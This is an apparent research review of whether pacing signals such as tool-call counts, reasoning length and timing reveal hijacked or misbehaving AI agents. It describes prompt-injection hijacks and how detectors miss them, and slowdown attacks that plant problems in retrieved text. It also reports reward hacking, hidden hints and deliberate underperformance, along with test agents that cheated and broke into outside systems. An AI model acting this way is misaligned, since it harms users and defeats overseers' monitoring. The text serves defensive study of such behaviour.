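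Suppose an agent normally makes six tool calls to summarize a user's email. Planted text could get it to make a seventh call that forwards one message to an outside address. It could also get the agent to abandon the summary halfway and use the last three calls to search for passwords, for the same total of six. A false notice that the user has cancelled the task might stop the agent after three. If the text only changes the address that receives the summary, the number and order of the calls stay the same. A monitor looking for extra calls could detect only the forwarded message, and one extra call is well within normal variation.

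Hijacks also differ in how long they last. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's AgentDrift dataset contains three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps, notices that something is wrong and returns to its task. In a delayed execution, the agent continues its task, inserts one harmful step and then resumes. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried a simple detector with six features, including the number of steps and any messages to outside addresses. It caught 88% of full hijacks, 23% of delayed executions and 8% of partial hijacks. It also flagged 10.5% of normal sessions, so it was less likely to flag a partial hijack than a normal session.

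### Testing call counts on two benchmarks

The most thorough test of such signals is the October 2026 study by Abbasi and colleagues. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and then tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all 12,536 AgentDrift sessions, including the tool results, so no agent ever ran. The sessions consist of 5,536 successful hijacks, 4,000 normal sessions, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", in which legitimate content looks suspicious, such as a colleague asking the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address. The AgentDojo sessions, by contrast, are recordings of real runs by five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 compromised runs and 392 normal ones.

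The detector closest to a pacing monitor reads ten figures for each session:

- the number of tool calls, the number of different tools, and the second divided by the first
- how often the agent calls the same tool twice in a row
- the number and share of calls to tools with names containing words such as "send", "delete" or "transfer"
- the average and maximum number of arguments per call
- the average and maximum length of the tool results, in characters

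The list contains no action rate, inter-action interval or step latency. It does include the number of calls, which is a form of tool-call frequency because each session handles one request. But an agent that made 12 calls in 20 seconds would get the same scores as one that made the same 12 calls in 20 minutes.

The detector is a logistic regression, which gives each figure a weight and adds up the results. On AgentDrift sessions not used in training, it had an AUROC of 0.830. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacks, it caught 79.5% and wrongly flagged 28.4% of clean sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were compromised, the detector would raise 294 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 16 would be real, a precision of 5.4%. It scores sessions only after they end, so its alerts would come too late to prevent any harm.

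Precision also depends on the mix of uncompromised sessions. Just over a quarter of those in this test were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues varied that share for a second detector, which also used tool names. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 11.7% when none of the uncompromised sessions were hard negatives and 3.9% when all of them were. An operator whose staff often send invoices and audit requests would therefore get more false alerts than expected from the headline figure.

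The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on each benchmark.

| What the detector reads | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten figures | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The ten figures and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The ten figures and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
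| The full text of every step | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as a coin toss on AgentDojo. For example, the one that combined the ten figures with tool names flagged 22.4% of normal AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of compromised ones.

The last column is a control, which shows the score of a detector trained on other AgentDojo tasks. That detector scored 0.741, so the ten figures contain some information about hijacks in AgentDojo. The other detector scored 0.482 because the weights that worked on AgentDrift were wrong for AgentDojo.

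Even the 0.741 score may be too high, because GPT-4o produced 81% of the compromised runs and the detector may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's behavior as well as a hijacked agent's. In another control, Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors on attacker goals that were not in the training data. The detectors that did not read the text then scored between 0.645 and 0.719.

Unfamiliar tools probably do not explain why the ten figures failed on AgentDojo. When Abbasi and colleagues left each of AgentDrift's five subject areas and its tools out of training in turn, the detector using only the ten figures still scored between 0.792 and 0.896 on the omitted area. Adding tool names made the detector worse in all five areas, because it had learned to rely on names that did not appear in the omitted area. Counts therefore have an advantage for an operator who often adds tools, provided that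 they measure something about hijacking.

### What the detector had learned

Much of the signal in AgentDrift came from the length of the tool results, which had the largest weight in the detector. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the two length features, the AUROC fell by 0.112 to 0.221 in every held-out subject area, leaving scores somewhere between 0.57 and 0.78. The two length features alone came within 0.053 of the full detector's AUROC.

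The weight was negative, so the detector treated shorter results as a sign of attack. This is odd because planted text makes a tool result longer. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, results containing an injection averaged 189 characters, which implies an average of about 77 for the others. The other results in attacked sessions must have been unusually short to bring those sessions' average down, and Abbasi and colleagues found that even the harmless steps in those sessions had short results.

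The likely cause is how Pinjari and Saint-Germain produced the data. Llama wrote each session in a single response, following different instructions for each category, and it apparently wrote shorter tool results when the instructions called for an attack. A real email server's replies don't get shorter because an agent is about to be hijacked, so the detector had learned a pattern in Llama's writing.

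In AgentDojo, where software returns the tool results, compromised sessions instead had slightly longer results on average. The effect was weak, and result length alone gave an AUROC of 0.558. The extra length probably comes from the injected text. A detector that has learned to associate short results with attacks will therefore tend to be wrong here. An attacker can also influence result length, because the planted text is part of the tool result.

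The length of a tool result measures how much the tool returned, not the agent's pacing. Of the ten figures, the number of calls measures pace most directly, but AgentDrift provides little evidence about it because its creators chose the length of each session at random, usually between three and eight steps. Attacked sessions averaged 5.93 steps and normal ones 5.44. Some of that gap may come from the definitions, since a session needs at least five steps to count as a delayed execution.

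AgentDojo provides better evidence because its agents chose how many calls to make. In that dataset, the number of calls alone distinguished compromised from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.675. This is the clearest sign in either dataset that hijacking adds work, though it is far too weak to use on its own. The difference may also arise because an agent usually needs one call to read the planted text and another to act on it, so very short runs are rarely compromised. Abbasi and colleagues removed runs with fewer than two calls before testing their detectors, which eliminated 38% of the normal runs and 3% of the compromised ones.

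In 101 of the compromised AgentDojo runs, the attacker aimed to stop the agent from completing the user's task. These attacks lower the average number of tool calls in compromised runs, and a monitor that looks only for extra calls would tend to miss them.

### Comparing actions with the user's request

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of safeguards for agents. It uses a language model to compare the user's request with the agent's actions so far and judge whether the newest step serves some other purpose. The model receives the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result, so it never processes the planted text.

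AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as its model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, where the transferred ten-figure detector scored 0.482. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck scored 0.856 and the ten-figure detector scored 0.830, so a test on AgentDrift alone would have made a few counts and lengths seem almost as good as a large language model.

The full-text detector also failed on AgentDojo, so reading text does not by itself explain the difference. That detector had mainly learned the wording of each dataset. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of its normal ones, so a detector trained there could succeed by searching for those phrases. AlignmentCheck instead compares what the agent does with what the user wanted. Abbasi and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for its success, though their experiment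 could not prove it. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so the 0.930 may be optimistic.

AlignmentCheck still produces mostly false alerts when hijacks are rare. With Llama, its standard decision rule flagged 90% of compromised AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of normal ones, for a precision of 9.6% if 2% of runs are compromised. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, which raises the precision to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version had a precision of only 5.4%, the same as the ten figures.

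### Detectors that use order or metadata

A hijack might change the order of an agent's tool calls even if it doesn't change their number. The TraceAegis detector, from Liu and colleagues, learns from normal traces which tools come before others. It checks whether a new trace follows that order and, if so, whether the steps make sense together. A clinic's agent, for instance, should look up a patient's symptoms before recommending a department, and should not send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

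Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Its F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. Abbasi and colleagues counted about half of the test traces as abnormal, so its precision would be lower in ordinary use, where abnormal traces are rarer. The first check suits agents that follow a fixed procedure. A coding agent can reasonably read files, run tests and edit code in almost any order, so a rule about order would be less useful to an operator. Neither check uses elapsed time.

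Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows that a pattern of tool calls can appear in every attack and still make a poor alarm. In these attacks, an agent reads a planted instruction and saves it to long-term memory, then retrieves it in a later session and sends information to the attacker by email or by sharing a document. When the attacker's address was available only through a logged memory tool, the agent had to look it up before sending anything, and it did so in all 289 successful attacks in tests of this setup.

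But agents also look things up in memory before sending ordinary email. A detector based on this sequence flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of normal sessions, and its precision was at most 3.85% when 1% of sessions were compromised. Leong had earlier recommended the sequence as a first filter but withdrew that advice. If the agent's software inserts memories directly into the prompt, no lookup appears in the tool log.

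Metadata did little better in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), which describes a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. It monitors agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One version reads only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code computed from the arguments, while the other reads the text of the arguments and responses. On tasks not in the training data, the metadata version had an AUROC of 0.640 and the text version 0.917.

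Zavrak attributes the gap to the attacks, which mostly changed what the agent sent to its tools or what the tools returned, rather than which tools it chose. Even the text version caught only 37% of attacks that changed just the arguments, such as replacing one file path with another.

The metadata version scored much higher, with an AUROC of 0.898, in an easier test where Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. It had learned which tools went with which tasks, and in this dataset that was enough to predict which sessions were attacks. A pacing monitor could fail in the same way if the compromised sessions in its training data happened to involve longer tasks.

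### The missing clock times

All of these detectors use counts, lengths, order or text, so none of them shows whether hijacked agents act at a different rate. An agent that makes twice as many calls in twice the time has the same action rate as before. Its rate may even fall if it first spends a minute reasoning about the planted instruction.

Researchers who time agents under attack usually do so for reasons other than testing whether the attack changes the agent's pace. *AgentSentry* (2026), a paper about a defence against injections, measures running time, model calls and tokens for both attacked and normal runs on AgentDojo to work out how much overhead the defence adds.

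*AttriGuard* (2026) offers indirect evidence that hijacks add work. The defence it describes should have roughly doubled the agent's token use, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the total stayed close to that of an undefended agent. The paper attributes this to the undefended agent spending extra tokens on the attacker's tasks, which the defence prevented. The result does not show how quickly hijacked agents work.

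*CoDeL* (2026) measures "attack latency" as the number of turns between planted text reaching the agent and the agent first acting on it. The term can be misleading because a turn may last a second or an hour. The count is still useful for monitoring because it shows how many turns the agent may behave normally after reading the text, and a monitor that checks only the next turn would miss a delayed attack.

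Some datasets include times but have other limitations. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, produced 35,026 timestamped traces by having a language model fill in templates. The timestamps are invented, so they cannot show how long a hijacked agent takes. Del Rosario also trained a language model on a collection that included these traces. In a small test, that model labelled 10 of 15 harmless traces as malicious. The training data was mostly attacks, and the model had learned to label almost any series of steps as suspicious.

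Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded timestamped logs and network traffic from 3,114 agent runs. But in the 416 malicious runs, the user had asked for something harmful, such as attack code, so the agents were following their instructions. The researchers tested 13 methods of identifying these runs from features of the encrypted traffic, such as the timing, direction and size of packets. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, which was easy because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better methods caught 85%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but the malicious runs came from only three kinds of task, all of which also appeared in the training data, so it may have learned to recognize those tasks.

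Leong's logs of 2,520 runs of agents with poisoned memories include real timestamps from hijacked agents, but Leong used them only to put the tool calls in order. Every session in the dataset was poisoned, and the comparison group consists of attacks that failed. The data could therefore be used to test whether successful hijacks run faster than failed ones, but not how either differs from normal work.

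No published dataset appears to combine timing measurements, successful injections and normal runs of the same tasks. AgentDojo supplies tasks with and without injected instructions, so researchers could create such a dataset by running the same agent on both and recording when each model call and tool call starts and ends. They would also need to log token counts, because otherwise they could mistake delays from a busy server for signs of a hijack.

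## Does the length of a model's reasoning reveal cheating, deception or attack?

Hardly anyone has timed hijacked agents, but several groups have measured how much models reason when they cheat, conceal something or read hostile text. The length of the reasoning alone is a poor sign of cheating or concealment, though it does expose attacks designed to make a model reason for longer.

### Cheating without shorter reasoning

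Developers train reasoning models partly by trial and error, using a program called a reward function to score each answer and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward function or the task, without doing the work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding agents, including Claude Sonnet 4, that found the solution to a benchmark problem in later versions of the same project's code. Those agents mentioned the trick in their reasoning, so anyone who read it could catch them. Reward hacking is harder to catch when the model's reasoning looks like ordinary work, which the paper calls implicit reward hacking.

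Copying an answer is easier than working one out, so a cheating model might need less reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained small models, including several from the Qwen2.5 family, to cheat by giving them mathematics and programming problems with loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. One set of programming problems came with the solution and an instruction not to use it, while the grader for another set passed any program containing the word "else". They also trained honest models on the same tasks without the loopholes.

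During training, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in the cheating and honest models, so it did not reveal that a model had started to cheat. The cheating models kept writing out solutions they did not need. In one example, a model worked out an answer of 2 for a chess puzzle, then gave 0 as its final answer, the number it had been given as a hint.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured how early in its reasoning a model could already earn the reward. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), has four steps:

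1. Cut the model's reasoning at several points, such as a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, the researchers collected five answers per cut.
3. Score the answers with the same reward function, flaws included, and take the average.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.

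A model that has its answer from the start earns the reward at every cut, so its area is close to 1. A model that is really working out the answer earns little until near the end. (This curve is not the one behind the AUROC, although both measures are areas.)

Suppose two models each write 800 tokens of reasoning and end with an answer that earns the reward. The table shows how many of each model's five forced answers earn the reward at each cut.

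| Share of reasoning kept | Honest model | Cheating model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 25% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 75% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The area is the sum of the average rewards for each pair of neighbouring cuts, multiplied by the gap between cuts, 0.25. The honest model scores 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7), or 0.275. The cheating model scores 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1), or 0.9. The threshold is the model's average score before training began. If that were 0.35, TRACE would flag only the cheating model, while a monitor counting tokens would record 800 for both.

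The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. TRACE's F1 score was more than 65% higher in mathematics and more than 30% higher in programming. They also gave a single cheating model questions with and without the loophole. In mathematics, TRACE's F1 score approached 1.0, while the larger model's levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 on mathematics models whose training data had loopholes in only a quarter or half of the problems.

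The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning could miss cheating. The cheating model often wrote a normal solution, then added a minus sign to the final answer. When the researchers forced it to answer early, its answers were already negative.

These experiments do not prove that cheating never shortens reasoning. The training settings limited responses to 1,024 tokens in mathematics and 600 in programming, which left little room for a large difference in length. One of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, dropped its reasoning altogether in response to the "else" loophole. TRACE could not score it because there was no reasoning to cut, but a simple token count would have shown the change. The models also had no tools, so the experiments cannot show whether cheating reduces the number of tool calls.

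A drop in length would still be ambiguous, because honest reasoning varies so much in length. In *SEER* (2025), for example, three models wrote on average more than twice as much reasoning when their programs failed as when they succeeded.

TRACE can also make mistakes. Suppose the honest model in the example reaches its answer after 800 tokens and spends another 800 checking it. The answer is available for the whole second half of the reasoning, so the score rises from 0.275 to about 0.64 and TRACE wrongly flags the model. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring how much training has raised the score on questions known to have no loophole. TRACE also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess the answer without reasoning. And if the original model was already cheating, the threshold will be too high.

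An operator cannot run TRACE on ordinary pacing logs, because it requires the text of the reasoning, a way to make the model continue from the middle of that text, and a reward function to score the results. Codex and Claude Code encrypt their reasoning, so their customers don't have the text, and many office tasks have no automatic grader. Checking one response in the example would take 25 extra answers. The method suits developers who are training a model and want to find loopholes in the training tasks. In one experiment for this purpose, Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked another language model what distinguished the groups, and it correctly identified the disguised answers. They advise caution about penalizing high TRACE scores during training, because a model might learn to cheat without producing them.

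### Why lying slows people down

The idea that deception should take extra time comes from research on people. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies in which 3,307 participants gave true and false responses on a computer. After correction for publication bias, lies took an average of 1.05 standard deviations longer, which psychologists consider a large effect. For two separate groups with normally distributed response times, a difference of that size would give an AUROC of about 0.77.

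The usual explanation is that lying takes more mental work. A liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and say something else, and may also have to keep the story consistent. Practice makes lying easier, and some researchers think telling the truth is sometimes harder than lying.

The effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Suchotzki and colleagues cite a recommendation to have participants respond as fast as they can, on a computer, with at least 20 measurements each for lies and truths. Older studies of interviews often used stopwatches and a handful of questions. Two meta-analyses of those studies found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites another meta-analysis, covering 41 studies, that found a small but reliable effect of 0.18. That would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55,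 barely better than chance.

People can also control how fast they respond. Critics of response-time tests have long raised this objection, and in 17 studies with 348 participants, countermeasures made the tests less effective.

In most laboratory studies of lying, a researcher tells people to lie, so these studies may not show whether people who choose to deceive also slow down. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, gave students a quiz with two questions that almost nobody could answer without looking them up. They told some students to cheat and gave others only the opportunity. In a later test, both the 107 instructed cheaters and the 142 who had cheated by choice took longer to deny recognizing the answers. However, the researchers had told everyone to deny recognizing them, so only the original cheating was voluntary.

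Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues later combined 21 studies with 792 participants in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* and again found that people told the truth faster than they lied. Individual experiments don't always show this difference. For example, in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, a small study of questions about a theft, true and false answers took about the same time.

This research does not apply easily to language models. A standard model does roughly the same computation for each token, whether the sentence is true or false, so lying can slow it down only by making it write more. A person's delay is a side effect of unseen mental work, but the length of a model's reasoning also depends on its training, instructions and effort setting.

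### Models that hide an influence or recommend a lie

The closest equivalent for models is a test of whether they reason longer when they leave something out of their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a statement that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. Young kept the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested, then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words referring to the hint.

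| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% | 4,832 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% | 4,276 |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 |

(In the other 0.5% of cases, only the answer mentioned the hint.)

Models that left the hint out of their answers reasoned slightly less, if anything, which is the reverse of the human result. The difference between the first two rows is too small to be useful, since Young's effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53. Young found no significant difference when comparing each model's typical length in one category with its typical length in the other. The gap in the table may therefore arise because some models both reason longer and disclose more.

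About 6.5% of responses reached a limit on output length, so the longest reasoning was cut short. This probably did not hide a large difference in the medians.

It is unclear how much of this is deception. Young suggests that models learn to omit the hint because training rewards correct, tidy answers, not because they intend to mislead. But in some cases the reasoning included a plan to leave something out. The keyword search would also miss a model that described the hint in other words. Every case in the table involves a model that followed a hint, so the comparison cannot show whether following one changes the length of the reasoning.

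Models that often failed to mention the hint most commonly reasoned at length, adopted the hinted answer and then gave a single letter as their visible answer. An operator might notice such a short answer, but a single letter is also an appropriate response to a multiple-choice question.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse relationship, how the amount of reasoning affects honesty. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest would mean losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option. In some tests it answered immediately, and in others the prompt told it to reason first for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

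Reasoning made the models more likely to recommend honesty, and more reasoning generally had a larger effect. This held for open models from three families, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. Reasoning also increased honesty in Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, but changing the effort level between low, medium and high made almost no difference. The effect seems to be reversed in people, since studies cited by Yuan and colleagues found that time pressure made participants more honest.

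The arguments in the reasoning did not seem to fully explain the extra honesty. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one model's reasoning without the conclusion and asked it to predict the recommendation. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the model went on to recommend honesty, but only 53% of the time when the model recommended deception. Rewording the question or running the model again often turned deceptive recommendations into honest ones, but rarely changed honest ones. The researchers think that continued reasoning gives a model more chances to leave a deceptive answer and settle on an honest one.

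These results do not establish that short reasoning is a sign of a lie. The researchers set the length in most of the tests, so the results show how length affects advice, not how much a deceptive model would choose to write. Even with no reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, so an alarm for short reasoning would mostly flag honest advice. Advising a user to lie also differs from lying to the user, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show what a model would do under real pressure.

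The three lines of research are compatible because they tested different things. Suchotzki and colleagues compared how long people took to lie and to tell the truth when they already knew the truth. Young compared models that disclosed an influence with models that did not, without limiting how long they reasoned. Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and measured the advice that followed. Only Young's experiment resembles the problem facing a pacing monitor, which has to infer concealment from the length of unconstrained reasoning. In that experiment, length was almost uninformative.

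### Attacks that lengthen reasoning

In a slowdown attack, an outsider makes a model waste time and money while it still gives a correct answer. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting unrelated problems in the articles, project files and other material that models read while doing a task. The models worked on the planted problem in their reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens in several of the tests. For the coding agents, it shows results for the most effective of three places to plant the text.

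| Model or agent | Task | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| o1 | Factual questions with web articles | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | Small software projects | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| GPT-5 | Factual questions with web articles | 560 | 3,610 | 6× |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | Small software projects | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
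| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | Small software projects | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assigning people to teams | 440 | 600 | 1.4× |

Checking the finished work would not have revealed these attacks. OpenAI's o1 answered every question about the short passages correctly with and without the planted text, and the coding agents' programs passed all their tests. Three commercial and open-source filters for hostile text flagged nothing.

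On the short passages, the attack made o1 write an extra 7,280 tokens per question, which would add about 91 seconds at 80 tokens per second. Those tokens would cost about $1.97 at the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, which is $270 per million output tokens. A user with a free account or a flat subscription would see only the delay, and the company running the service would pay for the tokens.

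Newer models are no more resistant to this kind of attack. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced an average of 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 produced 3,900. OpenAI's models showed a similar rise, from 2,180 tokens for o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5.

A monitor should track both reasoning and visible output, because tracking only one could miss much of the extra work that a planted problem causes. OpenCode's reasoning grew almost thirteenfold, but its other output only doubled, from 182 tokens to 389. In Claude Code, reasoning grew 2.8-fold while the reported output grew 4.2-fold, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. Kumar and colleagues explain that coding agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the planted problem.

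Bai and colleagues found roughly twofold variation between runs of the same problem, so the smaller increases, such as a 2.8-fold increase in one session, are weak evidence. A 46-fold increase on a simple question is hard to explain as chance. AWS suggests setting an alarm at five times the usual token use. If applied to reasoning tokens, that threshold would detect the attack on OpenCode but miss those on Codex and Claude Code.

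### Delays in robots

A long delay can be dangerous if the model is controlling a machine. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models that read camera images and were told to give a driving decision in one sentence. The attacker could place readable text in the camera's view but could not change the model or its instructions.

The researchers tried four texts on three models, using 3,000 road scenes. All four texts caused delays on average, with response times between 1.15 and 6.96 times normal. In a smaller comparison, ordinary text of similar length had almost no effect, so length alone did not explain the delay. The researchers also put a printed sign with one of the texts in front of a small robotic vehicle indoors. The three models then took 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03 times as long as usual.

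Some delays were much longer than these averages. One test in twenty added more than 29.5 seconds for the model with the shortest extreme delays, and more than 69.5 seconds for the model with the longest. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 410 metres in 29.5 seconds. Such delays would be far too long for any decision that had to be made on the road, although Han and colleagues did not test a moving vehicle, and a well-designed car would not depend on a model this slow for emergency braking.

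The extra time came from extra text. In one example, a model that saw harmless text wrote 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds, or about 14 per second. Under attack, it wrote 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds, or about 15 per second. Because the speed hardly changed, an operator who had both the token count and the time could rule out a slow server as the cause.

### Limiting the damage with a token budget

A slowdown attack works by making the model write more, so a limit on length can both reveal the attack and contain it. On the factual questions, o1 normally uses about 570 reasoning tokens, and the attack raises that to 7,150. If an operator set a limit of 2,000, it would prevent about 78% of the extra tokens and give the operator a reason to examine the article the model had been reading.

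An attacker who stayed below the limit could waste only 1,430 tokens per question. A limit on each answer is less effective for an agent that takes a hundred steps, because the attacker could add a little work to every step. The operator would also need a limit for the whole session.

A token budget can interrupt honest work, because a difficult question can use as many tokens as an attack, and a model that reaches its limit may not have answered yet. Han and colleagues suggest switching to a simpler procedure when the budget is nearly used up, such as giving a partial answer or passing the decision to a smaller model. That is easier for a driving system that needs one short decision than for a coding agent whose tasks vary widely.

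The operator should also keep the planted text from influencing the budget. Kumar and colleagues note that if software chooses its own effort level, an attacker might get it to choose a higher one. They suggest estimating the effort needed from the user's question, which is more trustworthy than the material the model retrieves.

Other defences also have drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues had another model remove irrelevant text before the main model saw it. This eliminated the extra reasoning in one version of the attack but roughly halved the answers' accuracy. In another version, the extra reasoning remained and no answers were correct. Rewording the retrieved text worked better, although one version of the attack still increased reasoning by half. Han and colleagues found that the opening words of a response often indicated whether it would be long, so a monitor could intervene within a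 few seconds. Such a monitor would not be content-blind, because it would have to read those words.

A budget offers little protection against attacks with other goals, such as redirecting a payment, which may need no extra reasoning.

### Sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Extra reasoning seems most plausible during sabotage, but a limited search of research papers found no measurements of reasoning length during sabotage or deliberate underperformance. Some may exist in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, which the search did not cover.

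*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some related evidence from experiments with prompts designed to make models sandbag, or do badly on purpose. GPT-4o-mini normally added 385 and 898 correctly. When given such a prompt, it reasoned about the consequences of giving too many correct answers and chose a wrong one.

The models nearly always stated the plan to underperform in their reasoning. In the arithmetic example, replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer, which suggests that the plan caused the mistake. Reading the reasoning would catch such a model much better than measuring how long it is. In some programming tests, however, the model planned to fail in its reasoning but still submitted correct code. If planning to fail lengthens reasoning, a monitor that measured length could flag those sessions even though the code was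 correct.

A direct experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give a model the same tasks with instructions to do them well, to underperform, or to insert a flaw that a reviewer would miss, and then count the reasoning tokens. They would need to run each task many times and check whether the sabotage succeeded, since a failed attempt might involve more reasoning than a successful one. They would also need to account for the length of the instructions and for any reasoning about whether to obey them, which an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might not need to do.

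A clear result in such an experiment would not guarantee a useful monitor. Suppose sabotage increases the average length of reasoning by 20%, and the standard deviation between sessions is half the average. With about 100 sabotage runs and 100 normal runs, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the lengths were normally distributed, the AUROC for a single session would be only about 0.61. The average of 25 independent sabotage sessions would be about two standard errors above normal, so a monitor would have a better chance of catching an agent that sabotaged its work repeatedly, provided the baseline came from before the sabotage began.

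## What did pacing show in real incidents?

Tests with planted attacks can show whether a compromise changes an agent's pace, but not whether anyone would notice the change and act on it. A few incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether people do. In the best-documented one, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

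The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. No outsider had planted instructions, so the agents were misaligned rather than hijacked.

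### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the break-in and one after it.

| Alert | What set it off | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which one source tries to connect to many machines | Traced it to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff said did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Unusual activity on an internal service that had failed late on 4 July under sustained high volume | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
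| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity-related calls, which concern who may access what | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

The first alert came closest to a pacing alarm because it flagged a port sweep, which shows up in connection counts, as the scans in the KDD Cup data did. It arrived within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access to the internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI staff investigated the alert and let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but a port sweep may not have seemed out of place in a hacking test.

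Traffic volume also led to the second alert, though more by accident. It made a service fail, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July while restoring it. By then the agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days. An alarm set below the traffic level that caused the failure would have given an earlier warning, but OpenAI has not published the hourly traffic, so it is unclear whether the warning would have come an hour or a week earlier.

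The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were using it to exchange messages again. A monitor would have had less than three days of data for a new baseline, compared with the two to four weeks AWS recommends. The workload was also about to change. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board. If 20,000 agents were running and those 1,200 doubled their activity, total activity would rise by only 6%.

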